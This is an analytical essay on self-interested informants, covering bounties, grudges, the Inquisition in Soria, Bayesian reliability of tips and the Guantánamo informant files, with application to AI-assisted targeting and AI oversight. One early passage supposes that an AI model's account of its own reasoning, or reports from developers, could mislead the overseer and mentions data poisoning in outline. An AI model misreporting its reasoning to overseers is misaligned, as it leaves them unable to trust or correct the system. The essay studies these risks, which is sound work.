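# Self-interested informants in AI-assisted targeting and oversight: how manipulated reports are detected

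## What a self-interested report is, and how payment changes its value

A self-interested report is a statement whose author gains or loses by what it says, whether or not it is true. Suppose that soldiers patrol a town they do not know well, and the army pays for information about insurgents. A man tells the soldiers that the shopkeeper next door stores weapons for the insurgents. He may have seen the weapons. He may also owe the shopkeeper money, want the shop, or need the reward. The soldiers cannot tell what he saw or why he is reporting it. If they act on the report, he has directed an armed patrol to a place he chose without breaking into any of the army's systems.

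Armies and police forces have long relied on informants whose own interests may distort what they report. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence, in two ways. AI systems help sort the reports on which armies and police act, and the people who supervise AI systems depend on information from developers, users and the systems themselves.

The neighbour is an informant, meaning any person, organisation or AI model whose report another party uses to make a decision. Some professionals use the word more narrowly. *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2006) quotes a British army definition that keeps "informant" for a casual source and "informer" for one who takes direction and payment. The officer who decides whether to raid the shop is an overseer, meaning anyone who must judge the conduct of a person, an organisation or an AI system, with or without AI's help. A regulator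 reading a company's safety tests is also an overseer.

A self-interested report can be true. During the Second World War, the Germans burned the Norwegian village of Telavaag and deported all its men after learning that British agents passed through it. The information was correct, and according to Kalyvas it came from a woman who had found out that she was not getting her share of the coffee and other goods the agents brought in.

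A false report doesn't always come from a liar. Kalyvas also cites a raid in Iraq in which a woman whispered to Iraqi soldiers that her neighbour disliked Americans and spoke of having grenades. The soldiers searched and found nothing. She may have invented the grenades, misheard a boast, or correctly reported grenades that the man had since moved. Mistakes and lies can look identical when they arrive, but they form different patterns over time, because a liar can choose a victim and study what the soldiers check in order to get past it, while someone who is mistaken does neither.

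Self-interested reporting differs from hacking. A hacker reads or changes data he has no permission to access, and passwords and access logs exist to stop him or show that he was there. The self-interested neighbour uses the channel the army built for him, so a security team could check every log and find nothing wrong.

### Motives, and what they bend

Intelligence officers traditionally sort their sources' motives into money, ideology, compromise and ego. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article by a former CIA case officer, still treats this list as the classic one. Asking what the informant stands to gain is more useful for judging a report. The gain is usually money, harm to an enemy or rival, leniency or privileges from the authorities, or political or commercial advantage.

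Payment mostly leads informants to exaggerate the seriousness of what they report and to change when they report it. Mulligan lists the wish for more pay among the reasons agents fabricate, along with lost access and the fear of being dropped. An agent who no longer hears anything useful still has a reason to keep reporting. One whose pay depends on importance has a reason to describe a courier as a commander, and one paid by the report can split a single fact across three reports.

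An informant with a grudge starts with the person he wants to accuse and then chooses an offence, usually whichever one will move the listener. Kalyvas quotes an American captain in Iraq who described informants calling a man an al-Qaeda leader because he had stolen a cow or married the wrong girl.

The hope of leniency also changes whom informants name, but in a different way, and a change in the Spanish Inquisition's rules comes close to an experiment on this. Until 1500 the Inquisition offered a grace period, customarily 30 days, in which people who confessed and denounced others would escape trial and burning at the stake. It then dropped the offer but kept its other procedures. In *Denunciation and Social Control*, Bergemann (2017) coded 554 denunciations made in the diocese of Soria between 1486 and 1502, and set aside 86 by Jewish denouncers, whom the change did not affect. While protection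 was on offer, 23% of denouncers named more than one person, compared with 13% afterwards. The share of accusations that concerned Jewish practices, the offence the inquisitors most wanted to hear about, fell from 46% to 27%. The share of denunciations that named people already dead fell from a quarter to 5%. The inquisitors did put the dead on trial, so a denouncer could give them a name they would accept without harming anyone living.

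After the protection ended, the share of accusers who named someone from their own village rose from 48% to 63%. When the accused lived elsewhere, the median distance between accuser and accused fell from 96 kilometres to 30. Bergemann interprets this to mean that people with something to gain from the authorities name whoever will please the authorities, while people without that incentive name their rivals. The Soria files do not record how the cases ended, so they cannot be used to measure how often people lied.

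Informants who seek political or commercial advantage mislead mostly by omission. A company may accurately report a flaw in a competitor's product without mentioning that its own product has the same flaw. Some informants also stage evidence. In one Guatemalan town, the army's local agents faked battles and painted guerrilla slogans on walls so that the army would think guerrillas had infiltrated the town and would leave the agents free to run a protection racket.

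These motives mix, and informants hide them. A frightened man may name a neighbour he also dislikes. In *‘It's Not Gossip, It's True’*, the first archival study of denunciation in Guatemala's civil war, Janssens (2020) examined police files from 1970 to 1985 and found that people denounced others for personal, opportunistic and strategic reasons. Janssens argues that for some people denouncing was a way to survive.

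### How a report reaches an AI system

Some reports reach an AI system as text it reads while in use. An analyst might give a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, two hundred tips to summarise and rank. This kind of triage now informs arrests and air strikes. The accusation against the shopkeeper would be one of those tips, and the model cannot visit the shop to check it.

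Other reports become training data. If a clerk files the shopkeeper as a confirmed insurgent, and engineers later train a model on those files to flag similar people, the neighbour's claim affects strangers and is no longer recognisable as a claim. Planting material to influence a system in this way, either in its training data or in a collection it consults, is called data poisoning.

A report can also bypass the system and go to the person overseeing it. The contractor who sold the army its ranking software may tell the officer that nine in ten of its top-ranked names proved right. A competitor may tell him that the software is dangerous. The model may produce an account of its own reasoning. If such reports mislead the officer, he may trust the software too much or switch it off, even when it works exactly as designed.

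AI can also help informants fabricate reports. Mulligan argues that a fabricator can now give a language model names, an organisation chart and his own past reporting, and get back plausible stories. Convincing forged photographs and documents used to require an intelligence agency's backing, but now anyone can make them with generative models. He offers this as a forecast from existing technology and cites no case of an agent caught doing it. If he is right, a detailed and well-documented report becomes weaker evidence, because people with no real information can produce one too.

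### What a report is worth

That last point has an exact form. The likelihood ratio of a report is how many times more probable the report is if its claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds, where a chance of 1 in 100 becomes odds of 1 to 99:

**odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio**

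In an invented town of 10,000 people, 100 are real targets, meaning people who do what the army is looking for. With no bounty, informants report 20% of the real targets and 0.05% of everyone else. When the army offers money, those rates rise to 60% and 2%.

| | No bounty | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets reported (of 100) | 20 | 60 |
| Other people reported (of 9,900) | about 5 | 198 |
| Likelihood ratio | 20% ÷ 0.05% = 400 | 60% ÷ 2% = 30 |
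| Precision (share of reported people who are real targets) | 80% | 23% |

The rule gives the same answer as the counting. Before any report, the odds that a given resident is a target are 1 to 99. Without the bounty, a report multiplies those odds by 400, to about 4 to 1, or 80%. With the bounty, it multiplies them by 30, to about 0.3 to 1, or 23%. Reports now identify three times as many real targets, but a given report is probably false, whereas before the bounty it was probably true.

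An officer in the field might easily miss that reports have become less reliable, since more insurgents are being caught and each report may read much as it did before. Payment brought in 233 extra reports, of which 40 (about 17%) were true. If he could separate these from the 25 that would have come anyway, he could go on trusting the latter. Mostly he cannot, so the good reports lose value because they are mixed in with the rest.

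This argument depends on the assumption that payment multiplies false reports by more (forty times) than true ones (three times). One reason to expect this is that people can report a real target only if they know of one, while anyone can name one of the 9,900 innocent people. The reporting rate for real targets also can't exceed 100%, which is only five times its starting value. The assumption would not hold for a bounty that somehow reached only well-placed witnesses.

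Bergemann's second case gives a rough idea of how much less reliable reports become when informants want something from the authorities. In seventeenth-century Russia, anyone could accuse another person of treason against the tsar. Prisoners widely believed that making an accusation might free them, and a man could halt his arrest or beating by calling out that he knew of treason. Investigators judged 74% of prisoners' denunciations to be fabricated, against 28% of those by free people. By that judgment, the odds that a denunciation was genuine were about seven times lower for prisoners. As Bergemann concedes, prisoners may have been more willing to lie in the first place, and the tsar's investigators, who sometimes used torture, were unreliable judges. Some of the fabrications were also crude. In 32% of the prisoners' cases, the denouncer never named anybody, apparently because the aim was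 an audience with a higher official.

The starting odds matter as much as the likelihood ratio. If the town held 10 real targets instead of 100, a report with a ratio of 400 would be right only 29% of the time, and one with a ratio of 30 about 3% of the time. An American officer in Iraq, whom Kalyvas quotes, said that one in a hundred tips from Iraqi intelligence had worked out. He was complaining rather than giving a count, but if the figure were exact and one in a hundred people in the area was an insurgent, the tips would have a ratio of 1, making them no better than choosing people at random.

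Bounties can still make sense. If following up a report means a short conversation, holding 258 of them to find 60 insurgents may be worthwhile. But if it means an air strike, or years in a cell, as it did for some of the men whose captors sold them into Guantánamo, the main result is the harm to the 198 people who are not insurgents. An army can also change what it pays for, so that informants lose something by making a false report.

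### Kalyvas on denunciation

Kalyvas's explanation of why people take private quarrels to an armed force begins with the force's lack of information. In a civil war, an army or rebel group that wants to punish people for helping the other side seldom knows who they are, and indiscriminate violence tends to drive people to the enemy. The group therefore relies on local civilians, who know the names. Kalyvas calls the resulting violence a "joint process" because the armed group uses force against targets that civilians have largely chosen.

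Denunciation gives civilians a rare opportunity to harm an enemy without committing the violence themselves, which most people strongly dislike doing. The accuser may gain property, but Kalyvas thinks the gain is often purely emotional. Because accusers need to know something about the people they accuse, the victims tend to be neighbours, colleagues and relatives. Kalyvas calls a denunciation "political" when its main motive is loyalty to a cause and "malicious" when its main motives are personal, and he considers malicious denunciations more likely. His theory does not depend on the proportion of each, because it is based on what restrains people rather than what motivates them.

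Fear of retaliation is the main restraint on denouncing a neighbour. If the army kills a man on a neighbour's word, his family can denounce that neighbour to the rebels. In Kalyvas's model, *x* is the satisfaction of seeing a local rival eliminated, *y* is the harm of one's own death, and *q* is the probability that the victim's family manages to retaliate. A villager gains from denouncing as long as *x* is greater than *q* × *y*. With his illustrative values of *x* = 33 and *y* = 100, a villager keeps quiet once the chance of retaliation passes about one in three.

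That chance depends on who controls the village. Where the two sides are equally strong, neither can protect its informants, so hardly anyone talks, and Kalyvas predicts little targeted killing. Where one side has complete control, people can denounce safely, but there are almost no collaborators left to find. By Bayes' rule, such low starting odds mean that most accusations will be false, and an army that understands this ignores them. Targeted violence should peak in between, where one side is dominant but the other still has some access.

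Fear of retaliation deters true reports as well as false ones. It may deter malicious informers somewhat more, because a village can often guess who had a quarrel with a man killed after a report, while a discreet informer with no known quarrel is harder to identify. Anonymity removes this fear, which is why armed groups both offer it and distrust it. American commanders in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar had the opposite problem, a lack of anonymity. They dropped a plan to have local sheikhs confirm a list of 1,400 suspects because few sheikhs would vouch for or against anyone in front of other Iraqis.

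The other restraint on false reports is checking. Kalyvas judges that the most effective remedy is probably to cross-check accusations and punish false ones. He cites the German army in the occupied Soviet Union, which had some false accusers whipped in front of their villages. Yet he found very few cases of effective checking in civil wars outside areas of full control, since it takes time and an efficient bureaucracy. One American officer in Iraq said of his informants' contradictory stories, "I am not freaking Sherlock Holmes." Armed groups fall back on profiling, so they accept false reports about people who look like the sort who would be guilty. Kalyvas adds that rewards and quotas make the errors worse. Bergemann says in an interview with The Wire, *See Something, Say Something*, that in peacetime, too, false reporting spreads where the authorities punish people with little investigation.

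Kalyvas thinks nobody can estimate the overall error rate. The best archival evidence he cites comes from the historian Peter Hart, who compared the Irish Republican Army's killings of supposed informers in 1916–23 with British intelligence records. Very few of the victims had informed, and most of the real informers escaped suspicion. The killings still deterred people, because neighbours could not tell whether a dead man had been guilty and tended to assume that he had. This makes armed groups less likely to correct their own mistakes, since violence against the wrong people can still get them what they want if it looks selective.

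Later research has supported part of the theory and narrowed another part. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2009) used the American military's wartime ratings of individual hamlets. According to the summary in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2012), targeted killing by the Vietcong was much more common in hamlets they mostly controlled than in those they held fully or were still contesting, as the model predicts. Other cases fit less well. In the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, Gonzalo Vargas found that paramilitaries managed targeted killings in areas close to rebel control, using information that came mainly from guerrilla defectors. Studies of the West Bank and Gaza found that Israel did something similar in areas largely under Palestinian control, and Rex Douglass found that the South Vietnamese government obtained intelligence even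 in rebel areas. Kalyvas accepts that a powerful enough force can get names from prisoners, defectors and threats, without waiting for neighbours to volunteer them. This weakens his predictions about where violence occurs, but it does little to improve the quality of the information, since prisoners and defectors have interests of their own.

The best recent data show that tips still have value. In *Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations*, Wright, Condra and colleagues (2025) analysed declassified records from Afghanistan for 2006 to 2014. They compared each district with itself from week to week, and found that civilians passed more information to the government and its allies after insurgent attacks had hurt civilians there. Anger may well have been one reason, in which case the informants held a grudge against people who really had done harm. More tips also led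 to more detentions of suspected insurgents and, in an average-sized district, about one additional roadside bomb found and cleared for every twelve tips about bombs. These effects were statistically small. The other eleven tips were not necessarily lies, since several people may report the same bomb. Tips about bombs are also easier to check, because a patrol can go and examine the road. A detention is weaker evidence that a tip was true, since the person detained is only a suspect and may be a shopkeeper whose neighbour wanted him gone.

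## What the Guantánamo files show about bounties and prison informants

Since January 2002 the United States has held nearly 800 men at its naval base in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. American forces did not capture most of them. To decide whom to keep, the military relied partly on what the men's captors and, later, their fellow prisoners said about them. Captors could collect bounties for handing men over, and prisoners could earn better treatment by talking about each other.

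Two sets of documents let outsiders examine how this worked. In 2004 and 2005, military panels called Combatant Status Review Tribunals decided whether 558 prisoners were "enemy combatants", meaning members or supporters of the Taliban, al-Qaeda or forces allied with them. Officials wrote an unclassified summary of the evidence for each hearing, and the Defense Department released 517 of these summaries. The prison's intelligence analysts wrote secret assessments of almost every prisoner, which WikiLeaks obtained and several newspapers published in 2011.

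### Who handed the men over

In *Report on Guantanamo Detainees* (2006), Denbeaux, Denbeaux and colleagues at Seton Hall University's law school coded all 517 summaries, using only the government's own account of each man. The two lead authors were also lawyers for two of the detainees. The team found that American forces captured only 5% of the men. Pakistan or the Northern Alliance, an Afghan coalition allied with the US against the Taliban, arrested 86% and turned them over while the US was offering large bounties.

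The 5% is a share of all the files, while the 86% is a share of only 56% of them. In the summaries for the other 44%, officials gave neither a captor nor a place of capture that would identify one.

| Captor | Share of all files | Share of files with a known captor or place |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistani authorities, or anyone in Pakistan | 36% | 66% |
| Northern Alliance or other Afghan authorities | 11% | 20% |
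| US forces | 5% | 8% |
| Other coalition forces | 2% | 3% |
| Other | 2% | 3% |
| Not stated | 44% | |

When both figures use the same base, the comparison is 47% to 5% or 86% to 8%, depending on the base. Denbeaux and colleagues argue that the government must know whom its own troops captured, so the summaries that name no captor probably describe men caught by someone else. That would bring the share not captured by American or coalition troops to 93%. This is a sensible guess, but the officials who wrote the summaries were setting out grounds for detention and left a lot out.

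The Defense Department later asked the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, to study the same files. Felter and Brachman (2007), in *An Assessment of 516 Combatant Status Review Tribunal (CSRT) Unclassified Summaries*, dropped one duplicate and found no captor identified in 286 files and only vague details in another 42. Of the remaining 188 men, Pakistani or Afghan forces had captured 163, or 87%, and American forces 25. This study for the Pentagon and the one led by detainees' lawyers found almost the same proportion. Common Dreams (2015) reported a Guardian analysis of military capture records, which found that nearly 85% of detentions came from foreign partners.

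There is good evidence that bounties were offered. One American leaflet in Afghanistan promised "wealth and power beyond your dreams" and millions of dollars for helping to catch al-Qaeda and Taliban "murderers". Another, printed to look like a banknote, offered about $4,285 for finding al-Qaeda's hiding places and telling the provincial intelligence service. The American Prospect's *Here's what can happen when you start imprisoning people without fair trials* reports that in March 2002 Afghan intelligence offered rewards for captured al-Qaeda fighters the day after a five-hour meeting with US Special Forces. Afghan officers would not tell reporters whether the Americans were paying.

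Detainees spoke of bounties from $3,000 to $25,000 in tribunal transcripts that the Associated Press (AP) obtained through a lawsuit and reported on in *Gitmo Detainees Say They Were Sold* (2005). Some said Pakistani tribesmen had slaughtered a sheep for them as guests and then sold them. A former CIA officer who had helped lead the hunt for Osama bin Laden told the AP that the stories sounded right to him. Another source, *they sold us to the Pakistani authorities for $5,000 per person* (2005), a post on the forum MetaFilter, includes testimony from a detainee who said his jailers demanded money and threatened to invent accusations and sell him to the Americans if he didn't pay. On his account, jailers also used the bounty to extort ransoms, and the men who ended up in American hands were those who couldn't pay.

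Detainees had an interest in saying they had been sold, and officials had an interest in denying it. JURIST's *Guantanamo prisoners say they were sold into captivity* reports that the CIA and the Defense, State and Justice departments denied any knowledge of bounties for random prisoners, and that Pakistan's information minister said nobody in his country had taken money for prisoners. A year later, Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, contradicted his minister, writing in his 2006 memoir, *In the Line of Fire*, that Pakistan had earned bounties totalling millions of dollars.

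The denials do contain a useful distinction between offers for named suspects and open-ended offers. The US openly ran a programme, Rewards for Justice, that paid for the capture of suspects it had identified by name. Someone who brings in the wrong man under such an offer will probably not be paid, because the US already knows whom it wants. The leaflets offered money for any member of a large and loosely defined group, so the person seeking the reward could choose whom to hand over. Denbeaux and colleagues add that people who turned in captives for reward often disappeared soon afterwards, so soldiers had little chance to question them.

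The 86% is the share of men with a known captor or place of capture whom Pakistan or Afghan forces handed over when bounties were on offer. It can't be read as the share who were sold, because the summaries don't record payments for each man. Pakistan could hand over a prisoner to please an ally, and an Afghan commander could do so to get rid of a rival. A bounty could also bring in a real al-Qaeda fighter.

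### Two counts of the same allegations

The two teams disagreed much more about what the prisoners had supposedly done. In the summaries, officials described each man's link to an armed group and then any "hostile acts" against the US or its coalition partners, omitting the second part if they had no acts to list. Denbeaux and colleagues found no hostile act in 55% of the files. Officials had labelled only 8% of the men "fighters for" a group, against 30% "members of" and 60% "associated with" one. Some of the evidence was very weak. Officials cited a Kalashnikov rifle in 39% of the files, though ordinary people in the region commonly own one, and in a handful of cases a Casio watch or olive drab clothing.

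Felter and Brachman concluded that 73% of the files contained evidence of a "demonstrated threat". They found hostile activity in 56% and identified 35% of the men as fighters. All but six files had at least one of their twelve signs of a threat.

Most of the gap comes from how the two studies coded the summaries. Denbeaux and colleagues counted a man as a fighter only if officials had used that label for his link to the group, while the West Point team counted him as one if any role described in his summary was a fighter's. A single item of evidence, such as attendance at a training camp or practice with a grenade launcher, was also enough to put a man at the West Point team's "demonstrated threat" level, and 125 of the 377 men at that level had exactly one. The team called evidence "definitive" if officials had stated it without qualification.

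JURIST's *CSRT summaries show most Guantanamo detainees pose terror threat* (2007) reports that Felter and Brachman, of West Point, accused Denbeaux and colleagues, of Seton Hall, of ignoring relevant fields in the files, reading phrases out of context and speculating. The criticism about context has merit. Denbeaux and colleagues treated a "guest house" as ordinary travellers' lodging and noted that Western tourists use them too. Felter and Brachman replied that al-Qaeda ran its own guest houses to move recruits towards the camps, and they could point to particular ones in some of the files. The two teams agree about rifles. Felter and Brachman put men linked only to small arms in a lower category because such weapons are widespread in the region, and they found that this evidence did not predict an allegation of hostile acts.

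Both teams had a stake in the result. The Pentagon wanted its critics rebutted, and its detainee office worked closely with the West Point researchers on the coding, while the lead authors at Seton Hall represented prisoners at Guantánamo. But anyone can recheck their counts because the files are public. In a later paper, *Guantanamo*, Denbeaux, Denbeaux and colleagues write that they never claimed everyone there was innocent, only that the government had no justification for denying the men a hearing before a judge.

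The more serious limitation is that both teams counted allegations. Denbeaux and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that everything the government wrote was true, and Felter and Brachman wrote that they could not comment on whether the data were true or complete. If a prisoner falsely told interrogators that he had seen another man at a training camp, that man would be counted in the 73%. Camp attendance appeared in 181 files, and in 44% of those the camp was al-Farouq in southern Afghanistan, which the prison's busiest informant often talked about.

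The West Point team's statistical models have a similar limitation. The team found that evidence of weapons training made an allegation of camp attendance 38 percentage points more likely, and took this as a sign that the model was accurate. Real recruits would produce that pattern, but so would an informant who placed people at a camp and then described what they practised there.

At least two dozen of the prisoners were Uighurs, members of a mostly Muslim minority in China, who had fled persecution there and then fled Afghanistan when the bombing began. The US government conceded that many of them had never been enemy combatants. According to Denbeaux and colleagues, bounty hunters had captured them in Pakistan, and the evidence against them (guest houses, rifles, unnamed associates) resembled the evidence against the other prisoners and was sometimes stronger. So bounties certainly paid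 for the capture of some men who were not enemy combatants, and the evidence in the files did not distinguish those men from the rest. But the Uighurs had a shared history that officials could check, so we can't apply their error rate to Saudis or Yemenis.

### Debts, rivals and anonymous tips

Kate Clark, the BBC's correspondent in Kabul when the Taliban fell, has tried to find out why each of the last eight Afghans at Guantánamo was singled out, first in a 2016 study for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research organisation, and then in *Kafka in Cuba, a Follow-Up Report* (Clark, 2021). In the follow-up, she argues that the allegations do little to explain why the US held these men, and that it helps more to ask who handed them over or informed on them, and what that person wanted. In her account, Afghan commanders allied with the US used American forces against their personal enemies,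 while Pakistan handed over "terrorists" for money or for political reasons.

None of the eight was captured on a battlefield. Clark told DW for *The Afghan experience in Guantanamo* (2016) that Pakistani or Afghan forces had handed over six of them, and that the Americans had detained the other two after tip-offs from unknown sources.

Wali Mohammed, a money changer in Kabul, was one of the six. Pakistan detained him in January 2002 and gave him to the Americans, who accused him of financing the Taliban and al-Qaeda. But the Taliban had jailed and bankrupted him when a currency deal with their central bank went wrong. He believes that Pakistan's intelligence service framed him to protect one of its agents, who owed him money, though nobody has confirmed this. He spent 18 years in detention, the last three in the United Arab Emirates.

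An Afghan force in the city of Khost arrested Mohammed Kamin and told the Americans that he had a GPS device with suspicious locations stored on it. The Americans then accused him of belonging to a string of armed groups, two of which, Clark writes, did not exist. She considers this the weakest of the eight cases. The US documents don't identify the Afghan force, so nobody can check whether its commander had anything against Kamin.

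The two tip-offs turned out differently. An anonymous informant told the Americans that Abdul Zahir had chemical weapons in his house, but he had none. Questioning revealed that he had worked as a doorman and occasional translator for an Arab commander, and the US recast him as a trusted member of al-Qaeda. Thirteen years later, a review board decided that the military had "probably misidentified" him and that his role had been limited. An overseer who judged the tip by the raid's outcome would have scored it as a success because the detainee had a real link to the enemy, even though everything the informant reported was wrong.

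The other tip accused Obaidullah, a shopkeeper in Khost, of making bombs for al-Qaeda. He confessed, then retracted his confession, saying that Americans had tortured him. When his case reached court, the government did not contest the torture claim and dropped the allegations that rested on the confession. The blood in his car, supposedly from wounded bombers, came from his wife when she went into labour. But after he got home, Obaidullah admitted that he had been a low-level Taliban insurgent. The tipster may have known this and exaggerated, or he may have guessed and been partly right.

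In his confession, made under torture, Obaidullah also named a "Karim" as his accomplice. The Americans took this to mean Bostan Karim, a seller of plastic flowers who had been his business partner and had fallen out with him. But the name is very common, and Obaidullah has a brother called Karim. Judges then cited each man's supposed guilt as evidence against the other.

Clark's eight men can't represent the 220 or so Afghans whom the US sent to Guantánamo, because she picked them for being the last ones there. She relies on interviews with former detainees, their families and lawyers, among others, and many of these people have interests of their own. She also writes that the prison held many genuine Taliban, including senior military men, alongside shepherds and taxi drivers. Some outside evidence comes from 2014, when the Taliban traded an American soldier for Taliban prisoners and did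 not try to get any of the eight back. That fits with the eight being unimportant, but it doesn't show that they were innocent, since it was also true of Obaidullah.

### Eight prisoners in 255 files

Analysts at the prison assembled what they called a mosaic for each man from the circumstances of his capture, the contents of his pockets, his own statements and what other prisoners said about him. In 2011, journalists at McClatchy, an American newspaper company, checked where the statements in the leaked assessments came from. In an analysis that Truthout republished as *WikiLeaks*, they found that analysts had used information from just eight detainees in the files of about 255 men, roughly a third of everyone who had been held there.

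| Informant | Files that used him | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Mohammed Basardah | at least 131 | Analysts questioned whether he had first-hand knowledge |
| Abu Zubaydah | about 127 | Interrogators reportedly waterboarded him at least 83 times |
| Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi | at least 38 | He said in 2004 that he had exaggerated his rank and invented ties between Iraq and al-Qaeda |
| Ali Abdul Motalib Hassan | 33 | He admitted exaggerating to seem more important |
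| Muhammad al-Qahtani | at least 31 | Interrogators reportedly questioned him for 20 hours at a time, and he later retracted statements |
| Mohammed Hashim | 21 | An analyst considered him "only partially truthful" |
| Abdul Rahim al-Janko | 20 | His account kept changing as he tried to please interrogators |
| Fawaz Mahdi | 6 | He had a severe psychological disorder |

These men had different motives. Hassan wanted to look important, al-Janko wanted approval, and al-Libi said he had made up the Iraq connection to avoid mistreatment or torture by Egyptian interrogators. Escaping pain is also a gain, and the hope of it pushes a prisoner to say whatever his questioner seems to want to hear, as the hope of leniency did for the denouncers in Soria.

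The counts for the eight informants add up to at least 407 appearances in about 255 files, so many files must have drawn on more than one of them. Someone reading such a file would see two or three prisoners apparently backing each other up, and would probably not learn that their reliability had been questioned. McClatchy's reporters found that when analysts used an informant's statements in another man's file, they rarely mentioned the doubts recorded in the informant's own file.

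The most important finding about the prison's informants is that warnings about al-Janko and Mahdi stayed in their own files, where they could not help the people they had accused, while their accusations were added to the files of the accused. This matters because the military already had much of the information it needed. One analyst had written that it was hard to tell what was factual in al-Janko's reporting, and another that the reliability of Mahdi's information would "forever remain questionable".

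There were exceptions. Analysts discussed al-Qahtani's retractions and concluded from other information that his first statements were true. CBS News' *Gitmo inmate freed after informing on 123 others* quotes a note that Basardah's single-source report of "detainee's training and fighting in Afghanistan" had no corroboration, which seems to be a warning in an accused man's file. The Pentagon would not discuss McClatchy's findings, saying the documents were stolen and still classified.

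### Basardah

Mohammed Basardah was well placed to have first-hand information. *Detainee-informer presents quandary for government* (Wilber, 2009), a Washington Post article based largely on military and court records, describes him as a Yemeni who had dealt drugs in Saudi Arabia and who told a hearing that he went to Afghanistan "just for the money". By April 2001 he was training at al-Farouq, and late that year he was a cook and fighter at Tora Bora, the mountain area where bin Laden was hiding. Pakistan arrested him and handed him over, so the person handed over in this case was an admitted fighter.

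At Guantánamo, Basardah began naming others who had been at the camp, in the guest houses or in the mountains. He got a cell of his own, McDonald's apple pies, chewing tobacco, coffee, a truck magazine and a CD player. A lawyer for other prisoners said he also had a video game console. He asked for asylum in the United States and a chance to join its military. Basardah said he informed because he had come to like the Americans and to question al-Qaeda's motives. At least one prisoner complained that Basardah had lied about him after an argument, so a grudge may also have been a motive.

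The clearest test of Basardah's reports came in 2004, when the military officer assigned to help another detainee with his hearing compared Basardah's story with the detainee's travel dates. Basardah had placed the man at an al-Qaeda camp three months before the man arrived in Afghanistan. The officer then checked the other men whom Basardah had placed at the camp in a particular period and found that none had been in Afghanistan at the time. He wrote that Basardah "should not be relied upon" and that it was hard to believe one prisoner could have information on at least 60 others.

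Two people familiar with the officer's report described it to Wilber, who doesn't say how many men were in that group. The travel dates are also only as reliable as their sources. For a different detainee, whom Basardah had placed at al-Farouq several months too early, the conflicting evidence included the detainee's own statements. Even so, a few confused memories can't easily explain why every case failed the check.

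The officer's remark about numbers matters as much as his dates. A fighter who spent months at a camp and in the mountains could honestly recognise some of his fellow prisoners. But if he recognises nearly everyone, his word about any particular man has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Interrogators, at least at first, drew the opposite conclusion and were delighted by how much he knew.

Earlier and later warnings had just as little effect. In May 2002 an interrogator advised against using Basardah for further intelligence, citing mental and emotional problems and his limited knowledge, but in January 2006 interrogators still recorded his claim that a prisoner named Saeed Hatim had operated heavy weapons at the front. In 2008 analysts wrote that others should verify anything he reported. Meanwhile, other officials used one of his identifications as a model in a guide to spotting threats. The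 government also told courts that he was reliable, although judges in several cases refused to believe him.

Newspapers disagree about how many men he informed on. The Guardian counted 123, according to CBS News, while McClatchy found his information in the files of at least 131. Neither account explains the difference, but they probably counted different things. McClatchy's total covers every file in which analysts used him, and in some of these they only pasted in his general remark that everyone caught at Tora Bora was guilty, which isn't informing on anyone in particular. The figure of 60 in Wilber's article is older because it comes from the officer's 2004 report.

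Basardah eventually earned the largest reward available, his release. Officials recommended it in 2008, partly because he had been so cooperative, and the US later sent him to Spain. When the leaked files came out in 2011, his statements were still helping to keep a British resident in the prison.

### No agreed truth and no comparison group

We can't tell how often captors and informants were wrong without knowing what each prisoner had really done. The tribunals' verdicts can't serve as a check on the evidence, because they mostly repeat it. The tribunals upheld the enemy combatant label for 520 of 558 men, but their members always presumed that the government's classified evidence was reliable, according to Denbeaux and colleagues, who examined the fuller records of 102 cases. In three of those cases, a panel cleared the prisoner. Each time, the Defense Department convened a new panel,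 and in one case a third, until it got the opposite answer.

The prisoners' own statements are better evidence, at least where a man admits something against his interest. In *The Current Detainee Population of Guantánamo*, a Brookings Institution study, Wittes and Wyne (2008) tallied the allegations and statements for the 248 men still there in December 2008. Leaving out the Uighurs, 143 had made relevant statements to the military's reviews. Of these, 92 admitted some connection with an armed group and 51 denied any. These admissions are the strongest evidence against the idea that captors mostly sold the Americans innocent bystanders. Wittes and Wyne also list 71 men whose names or aliases the government claimed to have found in material from al-Qaeda safe houses and similar sites. Such finds would be evidence that doesn't depend on a captor or an informant.

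The 92 admissions vary, however. Only 36 men openly acknowledged belonging to al-Qaeda, the Taliban or a similar group, or having a significant association with one. Another 34 admitted something less, such as staying in a guest house or spending time at a camp. Wittes and Wyne warn that the transcripts contain translation errors and that, according to defence lawyers, some men may have repeated things they first said under duress or to win favour. By then, the US had transferred or released 330 of the 558 men who had gone through the tribunals. Wittes and Wyne think the government considered the remaining population more dangerous, so the admissions of those who remained are a poor guide to those who had left.

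Another way to judge the prisoners is by what they did after release. The House Armed Services Committee's *Leaving Guantanamo* (2012) cites an official estimate that 27% of 600 former detainees were confirmed or suspected to have taken part in terrorist or insurgent activity by September 2011. Some of these cases are not in doubt. Abdallah al-Ajmi, whom the US sent home to Kuwait in 2005, drove a truck bomb into an Iraqi army base in 2008 and killed 13 soldiers.

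Earlier official counts were much looser. When the Pentagon announced in 2007 that at least 30 former detainees had returned to the fight, Denbeaux and colleagues could find descriptions of at most 15. Eight of those, including Uighurs living in Albania, had done nothing worse than criticise their detention in public. This objection doesn't apply directly to the 2011 figure of 27%, which came from intelligence agencies and covered more men over more years, but that figure still mixes confirmed cases with suspected ones.

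Even a perfect count of later violence would not show whether a man was a fighter when he was detained. A real fighter may stop fighting after his release, and an innocent man may take up arms after years in a cell. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, told the Senate in 2011 that the government was "not particularly good" at predicting who would return to fighting. Some men it had considered the most dangerous did not return, while some it had considered harmless did.

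To isolate the effect of the money, researchers would also need a similar group of men captured when nobody was paying. The 25 prisoners whom American forces are known to have captured are a weak comparison, because the group is tiny and American troops could also act on bought or malicious tips. American troops detained both Zahir and Obaidullah on the word of informants whom nobody has identified.

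American forces also screened detainees before sending them to Guantánamo. In the early years they detained thousands of Afghans, perhaps tens of thousands by Clark's estimate, and sent only about 220 of them there. The prison's files could therefore understate the harm the bounties did if screeners released many of the worst mistakes in Afghanistan, or overstate it if they mostly sent on the wrong people.

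## How intelligence services grade a source and a report

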